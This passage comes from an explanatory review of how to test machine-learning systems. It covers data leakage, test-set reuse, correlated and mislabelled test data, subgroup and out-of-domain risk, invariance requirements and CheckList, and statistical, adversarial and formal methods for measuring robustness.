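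The same problem arises when frames from one video are split between the training data and the test data, a mistake auditors have found in practice. With data collected over time, such as share prices, a random split lets the model learn from events that come after the ones it has to predict, so developers should test on the most recent data. Leakage can also happen before the split, for example when a developer chooses the most informative features using the whole dataset, which includes the test data.

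Some leaks remain however the data is split, like the hooks on the X-rays in Freiesleben and Grote's example. If recordings of different bird species come from websites with different audio formats, a model could learn to recognise the formats and still do well on held-out recordings. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend checking whether any single feature predicts the answer suspiciously well, and being sceptical of results that look too good. They would also bar the development team from inspecting the test data. NAAIMES similarly advises keeping test questions or answers private, because public ones may have been in a model's training data.

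### Using the same test set again

A test set loses its independence when developers use its results to choose between models, because it then serves as validation data in the machine-learning sense. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes this as violating the condition that the model and the evaluation data be independent.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a constructed example of how much choosing the best candidate on a test set can inflate its score. Developers compare 50 candidates on the same 200 test cases. The winner scores 92.0% on those cases but 86.0% on another 200 unused cases. Luck alone could account for nearly all of the difference. If every candidate has a true accuracy of 86%, scores on 200 cases have a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, and the best of 50 independent scores averages about 5.5 points above the true accuracy.

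Test-set reuse has been less of a problem on public benchmarks. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), theory predicts measurable overfitting when researchers reuse a test set for years. When researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image collections, accuracy did drop, by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but largely because the new images differed from the old ones, not because of reuse. The size of the test sets may partly explain this. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, picking the best of 50 equally good models would inflate the score by less than one point. The inflation would be larger on a certification test with a few hundred cases.

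Reusing held-out data is also riskier when a test produces several results, as a robustness test usually does. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the resources needed to keep reuse statistically valid can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. One remedy is to reveal less, as *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) does for AI agents that repeatedly test their own modifications. Its method returns only a pass or a fail and divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of earlier answers. Where enough data are available, it is simpler to draw a fresh sample for the final test.

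### Samples that resemble each other

Test cases that are independent of the training data may still depend on each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of this dependence using school maths problems built from templates. Over repeated draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only about half the time.

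The loss depends on the number of samples per source, m, and on how alike the results from one source are, ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Dividing the number of samples by the "design effect" gives the number of independent samples that they are worth:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For the templates, ρ was 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. In a hypothetical second case, a tester has 3,000 video frames, 30 from each of 100 clips, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 15.5, so the frames give about as much information as 194 independent images. Getting all 3,000 right would not be nearly enough to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

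ρ varies widely. For programming tasks from the same software project, Qiu found a median of only 0.034. Testers can estimate ρ from earlier results on similar data and use that estimate to plan the sample. The test itself may not give a reliable estimate, because a test with very few sources contains little information about how much sources differ.

### Wrong labels

A score on held-out data measures only how often a system's output matches the labels, and some labels are wrong. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a caller speaking Tamil has finished a turn, estimates that 97.1% of its own test labels are right. A system that scored much higher would be matching some of the wrong labels. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. On a test set with 3.3% wrong labels, a system that was always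 right would score 96.7% and fail a 99% threshold.

Labelling errors can push a score in either direction. Errors unrelated to the system's mistakes lower it. In a task with two possible answers and 3.3% wrong labels, a system with a true accuracy of 92% would score about 89% and probably fail a 90% threshold. But larger models can learn systematic labelling errors from their training data and repeat them in the test, which raises the score. *BigO(Bench)* also reports that correcting the labels of two well-known image test sets did not change the ranking of models. A stable ranking helps someone choosing between models, but not someone who has to show that one model exceeds a fixed level.

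Test sets derived from older ones can contain more label errors. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that label error rates in sets derived from ImageNet are 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as in ImageNet. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for these errors because they reflect only variation between samples. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, therefore has evaluators report which sources of uncertainty they considered and which they excluded.

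### Small subgroups

A random sample of 100 metal parts contains about 20 red ones. Even if the system judges all 20 correctly, that does not show it is more than 90% accurate on red parts, because a system that is exactly 90% accurate would get all 20 right 12% of the time. To pass at the 5% level, the system must judge 29 red parts without a mistake. To allow for a few errors, testers need a much larger random sample or extra red parts, which they must then weight when calculating overall accuracy.

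The usual formula for confidence intervals can understate the uncertainty in a small test because it relies on a normal approximation. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula is unreliable for small samples and recommends the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 84% to 100%, or a Bayesian alternative.

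Wiesbrock describes a more troubling case, in which a train system is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, even though the system misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock would apply the limit to each group separately. But showing that the system meets the limit for each group would take about 300 million encounters per group without a miss, far more than anyone could stage on real tracks.

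### Outside the reference distribution

Suppose the scratch detector judges all blue parts and 60% of red parts correctly. In a factory where 80% of parts are blue and the rest are red, its accuracy is 92%, and with a large enough sample it passes a 90% threshold. In a factory that paints half its parts red and half blue, the same system is 80% accurate. Testers who know the accuracy for each colour can calculate this without a new test, but they would need one to find out how the system handles green parts.

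Schweighofer and colleagues give a general limit on how much the error can change. If the right answer for each input stays the same, then

|error under p − error under q| ≤ d(p, q)

Here p is the reference distribution, q is the new one, and d is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. When the share of red parts rises from 20% to 50%, d is 0.3, so accuracy could fall by up to 30 percentage points, though it actually falls by 12. If the factory switches entirely to green, d is 1, and the formula puts no limit on the change in accuracy. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore audit robustness to deviations from the application domain as well as accuracy within it.

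*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) separates the two sources of risk:

P(failure) = P(failure | inside) × P(inside) + P(failure | outside) × P(outside)

"Inside" and "outside" refer to the intended domain of use, and a test on held-out data bounds only P(failure | inside). Suppose a test has shown that this probability is at most 1 in 1,000, but 2% of the inputs in use come from outside the domain and the system fails on a fifth of them. The overall failure rate could then be about 5 in 1,000, five times the test's bound. More held-out data would not reveal the failures outside the domain, because every additional sample would come from inside it.

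## Writing invariance as a requirement

A tester can find some failures that a held-out sample misses by changing inputs on purpose and checking what happens to the outputs. An invariance requirement says what should happen. Let f be the model, x an input, T a transformation and c its strength, with C as the range of permitted strengths. The basic requirement is:

f(T(x, c)) = f(x) for every c in C

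For example, x could be a photograph of a traffic sign, T a change of brightness and C the range from 30% darker to 30% brighter. If the model classifies the original photograph as "stop", it must classify it as "stop" at every brightness in that range. The equation doesn't include the correct label, so a model that classifies the same sign as "give way" at every brightness also meets the requirement.

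The requirement also has to specify which inputs it covers. If it covers every image, including already altered ones, it can force a network to give the same answer for a 2 and a 7 because a chain of small changes connects them, as in Hornischer's example with handwritten digits. According to *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024), avoiding this would require a strip between any two regions with different answers, in which either answer was acceptable, and networks do not learn such strips in ordinary training. It is simpler to apply the requirement only to a fixed set of unaltered inputs, such as the held-out images.

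### Variants for different outputs

Exact equality suits a system that picks one label from a short list. Other outputs need other rules. In this table, x′ stands for the changed input T(x, c) and δ for a tolerance:

| What the output must do | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | f(x′) = f(x) | A sign reader in dimmer light |
| Stay within a set distance | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ | A steering angle when a sensor is slightly off |
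| Change in a known way | f(x′) = S(f(x), c) | A box around a pedestrian when the image shifts |
| Move in one direction only | f(x′) ≤ f(x) + δ | A positivity score when someone adds an insult to a review |

The 2025 ISO/IEC draft calls the second property sensitivity, to distinguish it from stability. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) names two common ways to limit how much the output may change. "Standard robustness" sets a fixed limit, while "Lipschitz robustness" sets the limit at a constant L times the size of the input change, so small changes may have only small effects. Suppose a sensor can be off by up to 0.5 units and the steering angle may move by at most 1 degree. The matching proportional limit, with L = 2, allows 1 degree for an error of 0.5 but only 0.2 degrees for an error of 0.1. A controller that jumps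 by 0.8 degrees when the sensor is off by 0.1 meets the fixed limit but breaks the proportional one.

The proportional limit is stricter than the fixed limit, and may be too strict to use as a pass mark. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of clothing and traffic signs, then used a verification tool to check each test image. No network met the proportional limit on any image, but networks trained towards that limit met the fixed limit on 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the traffic signs, compared with 66% and 24% for networks trained towards the fixed limit. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) uses a fixed limit to check a drone's controller, and notes that a controller can meet this limit while violating the proportional one.

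The third rule, in which the output should change in a known way, S, is often called equivariance. If the image shifts 20 pixels to the right, the box around a pedestrian should do the same. This rule needs a tolerance of a few pixels and an exception for shifts that push part of the pedestrian out of the frame, because the correct box then becomes smaller.

The fourth rule suits cases where people know which direction the output should move but not how far. Adding "the staff were rude" to a hotel review should not make the predicted sentiment more positive, although nobody can say exactly how much more negative it should become.

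### Staying right and staying the same

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, define two requirements for systems that interpret images. Both apply to a range of changes that do not affect human performance, which they estimated in experiments with people. Correctness preservation requires performance on the changed images to be at least as good as on the originals:

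m(changed images) ≥ m(original images)

Here m is a metric such as accuracy. It compares outputs with true labels, so this requirement needs labelled data. An altered image can keep the original's label as long as the change does not affect the right answer.

Prediction preservation compares the system's outputs with each other and needs no labels. Let s be the share of image pairs for which the system gives the original and the changed version the same label. The requirement is:

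s(all permitted changes) ≥ s(smallest changes)

Hu and colleagues used the smallest changes as the benchmark because they thought the more obvious rule, requiring s to be 100%, might be unachievable.

An example with invented figures shows how far the two requirements can diverge. A system answers yes or no in 1,000 cases, first on the original images and then on dimmed ones:

| | Right after dimming | Wrong after dimming | Total |
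|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 890 | 60 | 950 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Accuracy fell by two percentage points, from 95% to 93%, yet 100 predictions changed, or 10%. The 40 corrections hid most of the 60 new errors. With a permitted drop of three points the system passes, but if at most 5% of predictions may change, it fails. (Under the definition that Hu and colleagues give for correctness preservation, which permits no drop, it fails as well.)

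The figure that matters depends on the use. A factory that only counts defective parts may care about accuracy alone. A clinic that photographs the same eye twice in different light will have trouble if one patient in ten gets two different answers. But prediction preservation counts the 40 corrections as failures. A clinic with labelled data could instead limit only the share of right answers that become wrong, which here is 60 in 950, or 6.3%.

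For yes-or-no answers, the two figures are linked:

share of predictions changed = drop in accuracy + 2 × share of cases that went from wrong to right

Only cases that were wrong at first can become right, so few changes can be hidden when a system starts with few errors. In the example, the share could not have exceeded 12%.

This link casts doubt on some of the evidence that accurate systems can be inconsistent. Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers on telling cars from other objects. Under image compression, one ranked second of seven for correctness preservation but last for prediction preservation. Its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.6%, and about 6% of its predictions changed. But at those accuracies, at most 4% of yes-or-no answers could have changed, so the figures cannot describe the same answers on the same images.

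In their other example, a classifier ranked first for correctness under added noise but fifth of six for prediction preservation, for a different reason. It kept 99.7% of its predictions, more than any of its rivals, but its benchmark was also higher because it had kept 99.8% under the smallest changes. A relative benchmark can be too lenient, as can a limit on the performance drop, so a written requirement should also set a minimum share of unchanged predictions.

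### Tests without known answers

Long before they tested neural networks, programmers had to test programs without knowing the correct outputs. Checking whether a program has found the shortest route through a large road network, for example, is hard because it requires another program that is known to be right. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running the program again on a related input and checking whether the two outputs are consistent. If the shortest route from A to B is 34 km, the shortest route from B to A must also be 34 km. If the route passes through C, the shortest distances from A to C and from C to B must add up to 34 km. A mismatch proves that the program contains an error, even if nobody knows the true distance.

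Chen and colleagues also used correct answers to find hidden faults. In one example, a program looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly finds 25 in sixth place, but a mistake in the program makes it skip an entry. They next search for the neighbours of 25, which are 18 and 40, and the program reports that neither is in the list.

Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Invariance is one kind, and all four rules in the table above can serve as relations. A relation holds only under certain conditions. For instance, the rule about swapping A and B can fail in a city with one-way streets. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) reports that people currently choose relations by hand, which takes a deep understanding of the system and its subject, and that a system can satisfy every relation and still contain faults. For example, a route planner that overstated every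 distance by 10% would satisfy both of the rules above.

### CheckList

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to software that processes language. Their method, CheckList, organises tests in a grid. Each row is an ability, such as coping with typing errors, recognising names or understanding negation, and each column is one of three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple labelled examples. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction or to a known answer. For instance, if a system judges whether two questions mean the same thing, replacing "England" with "Turkey" in only one of them should make it answer no.

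The invariance and directional tests need no labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on unlabelled tweets to airlines. In November 2019 they tested the commercial services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold for judging whether a text is positive or negative. These are some of the failure rates:

| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
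| Add a random link or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Replace one place name with another | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a negative phrase such as "You are lame" | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

The first three rows are invariance tests. A system failed only if its label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, so these rates may leave out some label changes. The last row is a directional test, which a system failed if its score became more positive by more than 0.1.

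The research models BERT and RoBERTa had surpassed human accuracy on a benchmark for spotting duplicate questions. But when Ribeiro and colleagues swapped the order of the two questions, BERT changed 4.4% of its answers and RoBERTa changed 2.2%. Adding a single typo changed 18.2% of BERT's answers and 12.0% of RoBERTa's.

Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's service. The team had already tested the service extensively, but it implemented about 20 new tests and found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people had two hours to test a model. Those without guidance found 2.2 significant bugs on average, those with a list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had tools for generating examples found 6.2. The experiment supports the list of abilities more than the invariance tests, because the participants wrote only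 minimum functionality tests.

The failure rates describe systems that developers have long since replaced, but testers still use the method. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft takes its examples of stability tests for text from CheckList, and *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025) applies this kind of software testing to large language models.

### Changes that should alter the answer

The main objection to invariance requirements is that a system can satisfy them by ignoring things that matter. In the extreme case, it could call every X-ray healthy. A change meant to be harmless can also alter the right answer. Swapping two neighbouring letters turns "trail" into "trial", which should not affect a word count but should change a translation.

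*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) uses an oracle, such as a human judge, to separate the two kinds of change. A change is a nuisance if the oracle's answer stays the same and semantic if it does not. An invariance requirement should cover only nuisance changes, because a model that keeps its answer under a semantic change is too invariant.

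Jacobsen and colleagues showed how severe this can be with an image classifier that turns an image into a long list of numbers without losing information, so it can also turn a list back into an image. The classifier uses only the first 1,000 numbers to score 1,000 possible classes. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. They produced nearly the same effect in a conventional network.

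An ordinary test on held-out data did not reveal the problem, because the reversible classifier was wrong on 29.5% of the images, about the same as comparable networks. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the standard training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough clues to predict the label but not for using all the relevant ones. But they constructed the pictures deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often users would encounter such failures.

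Training a classifier to ignore small changes can also make it ignore changes that matter. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes were more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes that altered the true class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a model proven to read 87% of handwritten test digits correctly under any pixel changes up to a certain size. But changes within that size could turn a 3 into what people saw as a 5, while the model still read it as a 3. On such altered images, the model's accuracy against human labels was only about 60%. The proof was valid, but the requirement was wrong because it covered changes large enough to produce a different digit.

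A smaller limit on the size of perturbations would help, but no single limit suits every image. One handwritten 3 may need only a short extra stroke to become a 5, while another would have to be completely redrawn. A limit small enough to keep the first image a 3 would exclude many harmless changes to the second.

The experiment by Casadio and colleagues also shows that stability guarantees little about correctness. Their traffic-sign network trained towards the proportional limit had outputs that stayed within the fixed limit on 97% of test images, but the tool could confirm that it kept choosing the correct sign on only 4.5%. A rule requiring f(T(x, c)) to equal the true label for every permitted c would avoid this gap. Casadio and colleagues advise against using such a rule for training, because it penalises a network that is stable but wrong and so mixes accuracy with robustness. Accuracy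 and robustness are therefore worth measuring separately, though a finished system usually needs both.

### Pairing invariance with other requirements

The usual reply to the objection is to combine invariance with an accuracy threshold and with tests in which the output must change. The threshold rules out a model that always gives the same answer, but not subtler failures like that of the reversible classifier, which had a normal error rate. The tests that require a change are therefore also necessary. In the CheckList results, Microsoft's service was the least affected of the three by typing errors and changes of place name, yet it failed every test built on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", where the last words should reverse the predicted sentiment.

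Reporting several measures also makes it harder to improve one at the expense of the others. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) use the title term for systems that get better on a specified measure, such as an invariance test, but worse at their main task or on other measures. They examined 74 papers that measured properties beyond ordinary task performance. Researchers tried to improve the property in 62 of them, but only 48 looked at how this affected other measures.

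For a system that reads speed-limit signs, a combined requirement might look like this, with invented figures:

- On held-out photographs from the intended roads, the system reads at least 98% of signs correctly.
- When a tester makes a photograph up to 30% darker or brighter, the reading stays the same in at least 99% of cases.
- When a tester replaces the number on a correctly read sign with another valid limit, the system reads the new number in at least 98% of cases.

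A system that always answers "50" meets the second condition but fails the other two. A system that recognises signs by their surroundings, such as by treating every sign near a school as a 30, might meet the first two but would fail the third. The third condition covers only the alterations that testers thought to include. If no tester adds a panel saying that the limit applies only at night, a system that ignores such panels could still pass.

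## Measuring how often invariance fails

The rule for speed-limit signs allows the reading to change in 1% of cases but doesn't define a case. A case could be one altered copy of a photograph, or a photograph together with all its permitted alterations. The same system can pass under one definition and fail under the other. Exact invariance almost never holds, so nearly every invariance requirement needs a method for counting failures.

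### Three ways to count

Let v(x) be the chance that a random permitted perturbation changes the system's output for input x. This chance depends on how the perturbations are drawn, for example with every brightness in the range equally likely. A requirement can then limit any of these figures:

| Count | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Inputs that at least one permitted perturbation can upset | share of inputs with f(T(x, c)) ≠ f(x) for some c in C |
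| Average | The violation rate over inputs and perturbations | average of v(x) over all inputs |
| Per-input probability | Inputs that fail too often | share of inputs with v(x) > ρ, where ρ is the limit |

Suppose a tester has 100 photographs and the average violation rate is 1%. Two very different systems could produce this figure:

| | Every photograph fails 1% of the time | One photograph always fails |
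|---|---|---|
| Average violation rate | 1% | 1% |
| Photographs that can fail | 100 | 1 |
| Photographs that fail more than 5% of the time | 0 | 1 |

The first system looks worse on the worst-case count but better on the per-input count with a 5% limit. It is also easier to repair, because if failures are independent, taking three pictures and using the majority answer reduces its failure rate from 1% to 0.03%. Retaking the picture does not help with the photograph that always fails, which is serious if the photographs are patients' scans.

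The average failure rate puts some limit on how many inputs can fail often. If the average is 1%, at most 20% of inputs can fail more than 5% of the time, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 1%.

The counts also differ on real networks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained image classifiers. One ordinary network classified 94.9% of small photographs correctly. When random noise changed each pixel value by up to 0.03, the network kept its correct answers 97.6% of the time on average, and it failed at most 1% of the time on 89.8% of the images. Its accuracy was zero under a search for adversarial perturbations. The published figures imply that at least 47% of the random failures came from 5% of the images.

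The two noise figures cover only images that the network initially classified correctly, whereas the adversarial figure covers all images. Zhang and colleagues found that code from an earlier project also included images that were misclassified from the start, so an unchanged wrong answer can count as a success. A requirement should therefore specify which inputs to include in the measurement.

### Random sampling

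The simplest way to estimate v(x) is to draw random perturbations, run the system on each altered input and count how often the output changes. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, use this method to check individual predictions. They first model the likely disturbances for each input separately, because a temperature sensor, for example, may be less precise at some temperatures than at others.

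They tried it on a network that predicts whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria is below 10 km. The network uses ten weather variables from a dataset that also contains ten alternative estimates of the weather at each time. These estimates showed how uncertain each variable was and which errors tended to occur together. Many predictions hardly ever changed under these errors, and none had more than a 50% chance of changing.

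The distance to the nearest adversarial perturbation ranked the predictions differently, because it reflects only the closest point at which the answer changes. One input may be close to such a point in one direction and safe in all others, while another has slightly more distant failures in every direction. Scher and Trügler suggest that an insurer could use the probability to find applications where a small error in the data would change the decision, and have a person review them.

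As in tests on held-out data, 299 draws without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that v(x) is below 1%, but only for that one input. Repeating this for 1,000 inputs takes 299,000 runs of the system. If only the average is needed, testing many inputs with one perturbation each is more efficient, because altered copies of the same photograph tend to give similar results. Either result holds only for the distribution the tester sampled from.

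The precision of the estimate depends on the number of draws and the failure rate, not on the number of variables, although Scher and Trügler consider the method unsuitable for inputs with many variables. The harder problem with images is describing realistic disturbances to thousands of pixels.

Rare failures are hard to measure for any kind of input. If one perturbation in a million causes a failure, 10,000 draws will find no failures 99% of the time, and a million draws will find none 37% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing even one failure requires three million draws, and estimating the rate to within roughly 10% requires about 100 million.

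### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, break a rare event into a series of more common ones. They use the scores that a network gives to each possible answer. The "failure score" of an altered input is the highest score among the other answers minus the score of the original answer. It is negative at first and reaches zero when the output changes. The method works like this:

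1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and calculate the failure score of each.
2. Keep the 1,000 with the highest failure scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first level, which a random perturbation has about a 10% chance of reaching.
3. Copy these survivors at random until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
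4. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, or until the estimated probability is too small to matter.

Each round multiplies the estimate by about 0.1, so estimating a failure rate of one in a million takes about six rounds. In each round, the tester only has to observe events that occur about one time in ten.

Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 properties it was supposed to have, 172 could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the 172, even with ten billion draws for each.

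At these settings, each round takes about ten million runs of the network, so plain sampling would need fewer runs just to find a one-in-a-million failure. Splitting is more efficient for rarer failures, because a failure that is ten times as rare adds only one round, while plain sampling needs ten times as many runs.

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) describes a leaner version that can work with just two altered inputs. At each step, it discards the input with the lower failure score and replaces it with a randomly altered copy of the other. If 64 replacements produce no failure, the tester can conclude with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below one in ten billion. At 40 runs per replacement, this takes about 2,600 runs, compared with 46 billion for plain sampling. On a standard network for large photographs,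 a test with a failure-probability limit of 10⁻¹⁵ took about half a minute per image.

The calculation assumes that the random moves explore the permitted perturbations thoroughly. They may not if a failure lies in a small region away from where the scores rise. Tit and colleagues compared their test with a formal verifier on 225 questions about networks that help drones avoid collisions. The verifier could not certify 112 of these, but the statistical test passed nine of the 112, even with a limit of 10⁻⁵⁰. Tit and colleagues attribute this to the limit still being too high. Alternatively, the moves may never have reached the failures, in which case the stated confidence would be too high.

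Both versions need the network's scores, so they don't work on a service that returns only a label. They don't need access to the network's internal workings, although Tit, Furon and Rousset, in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, later used these to guide the search.

### Searching for adversarial perturbations

An adversarial search, such as the step-by-step attacks on the kidney cancer network, looks directly for a perturbation that makes the system fail. It needs no assumption about how often each perturbation occurs. Any failure it finds is conclusive, because anyone can confirm it by running the system on the altered input. If it finds none, there may still be failures that it missed.

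A search for perturbations that cause errors can miss many of them. One network in *PRBench*, whose training had emphasised the worst results under random noise, classified 42% of images correctly under a ten-step search and 33% under a twenty-step search of the same kind, but none under a different method. A requirement that relies on a search should therefore specify the method, the number of steps and the number of starting points. More steps and starting points make a pass more informative but take more computation.

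### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove that no permitted perturbation changes the output. Many verifiers calculate the range of values that each part of the network can take. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes:

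y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂

Since z equals 2x₁, it lies between −2 and 2. A simple verifier that keeps only the ranges finds that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, and concludes that z lies between −4 and 4. It therefore cannot prove that z stays below 3, although this is true. Better verifiers track how each value depends on the original inputs. If their ranges are still too wide, a "complete" verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation until it proves every case, finds a failure or runs out of time.

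A pass from a formal verifier covers every permitted perturbation of the tested input, however rare. It does not cover other inputs, and it requires a mathematical description of the perturbations, such as a range for each pixel. Verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers are faster but leave many cases undecided. In experiments by Tit and colleagues on handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.06, one such verifier certified 28% of images, while their statistical test passed 93%. The true share of images with no failure lies between these figures if the verifier is correct and the statistical test did not overlook common failures.

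The annual competition for verifiers gives an idea of the scale that researchers now attempt. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report 30 benchmarks, containing 3,618 questions, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The largest network in 2026 has 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because another network with up to 67 million parameters has only two inputs.

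The competition's vision transformers, which use the same basic design as large language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The team that proposed them kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. They classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The questions cover changes to each pixel of at most 1/255 of its range.

Memory is one of the obstacles. Vorobyov and Ilyushin almost halved the peak memory per processor by splitting the calculation between two processors, but this made the calculated ranges much wider in deeper networks. Splitting only the storage of the weights left the ranges exactly the same and reduced peak memory by 34–39%.

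Verifiers can also make mistakes. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Two researchers used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build, in two months, the verifier that came second in 2026. Even a correct proof may assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. In earlier years, the organisers allowed a small tolerance when checking failures, so one verifier could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as right. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules, but they acknowledge that rounding can still decide borderline cases.

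### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes a system easier to certify by changing how it classifies images. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely alters the noisy copies as a whole, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer would get at least a share p of the votes, where p is more than half. Then no change smaller than R can alter the result:

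R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If σ is 0.25 and p is 99%, R is 0.58. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, that R would allow every value to change by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a single value to change by almost 0.58.

Zhao (2025) points out in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that this is a worst-case guarantee, although the method uses random noise. It covers every change smaller than R, with a small risk that the sampled votes overstated p. Increasing R soon requires far more noisy copies. At 99.9% confidence and the same σ, R is 0.62 if 1,000 copies all agree and 0.95 if 100,000 do. More noise would increase R for the same majority, but it also makes images harder to recognise. The guarantee applies only to the voting system, so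 each prediction in deployment requires many runs of the network.

### Counting only usable performance

The methods described so far test a fixed range of perturbations. Expected Viable Performance (EVP) measures how performance declines as perturbations get stronger, and excludes performance too poor to be useful. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a mail sorter that saves money only if its error rate is at most 5%. Raising its accuracy from 60% to 70% would be worthless, because the business still would not use it.

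EVP is the area under the performance curve up to the point where performance becomes too low:

EVP = ∫₀ᴰ a(δ) dδ

Here a(δ) is performance at perturbation strength δ, and D is the strength at which it first falls below the usable threshold τ. Consider two models with invented accuracies:

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 97% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 91% | 80% |

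With straight lines between the points and a threshold of 90%, Model A has an EVP of 1.37 and Model B has 2.86. Raising the threshold to 95% lowers Model A's EVP to 1.09 and Model B's to zero. McCoppin and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real image classifiers. An ordinary network did best at thresholds above about 95%, but networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations did better at lower thresholds.

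EVP is more useful for comparing models than for setting a pass mark. A buyer cannot tell from a score of 2.86 whether the model is still usable at strength 2.5. A requirement of at least 90% accuracy at every strength up to 2.5 is clearer. The basic formula also gives equal weight to all strengths, although light fog may be much more common than thick fog. McCoppin and colleagues describe a more general version that weights strengths by probability. Both versions require separate tests at many strengths, which takes a lot of computation if each test involves an adversarial search.

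### Worst case or probability

Webb and colleagues argue that most applications can accept some risk. The maker of a self-driving car already knows that a large network will sometimes fail, so proving that failures exist is of little help, but knowing their probability could help the maker decide whether to sell the car. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise describes training against worst-case perturbations as overly conservative, and proposes robustness to most perturbations instead of all. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) suggests statistical measures for applications where adversarial robustness cannot be achieved or is inappropriate.

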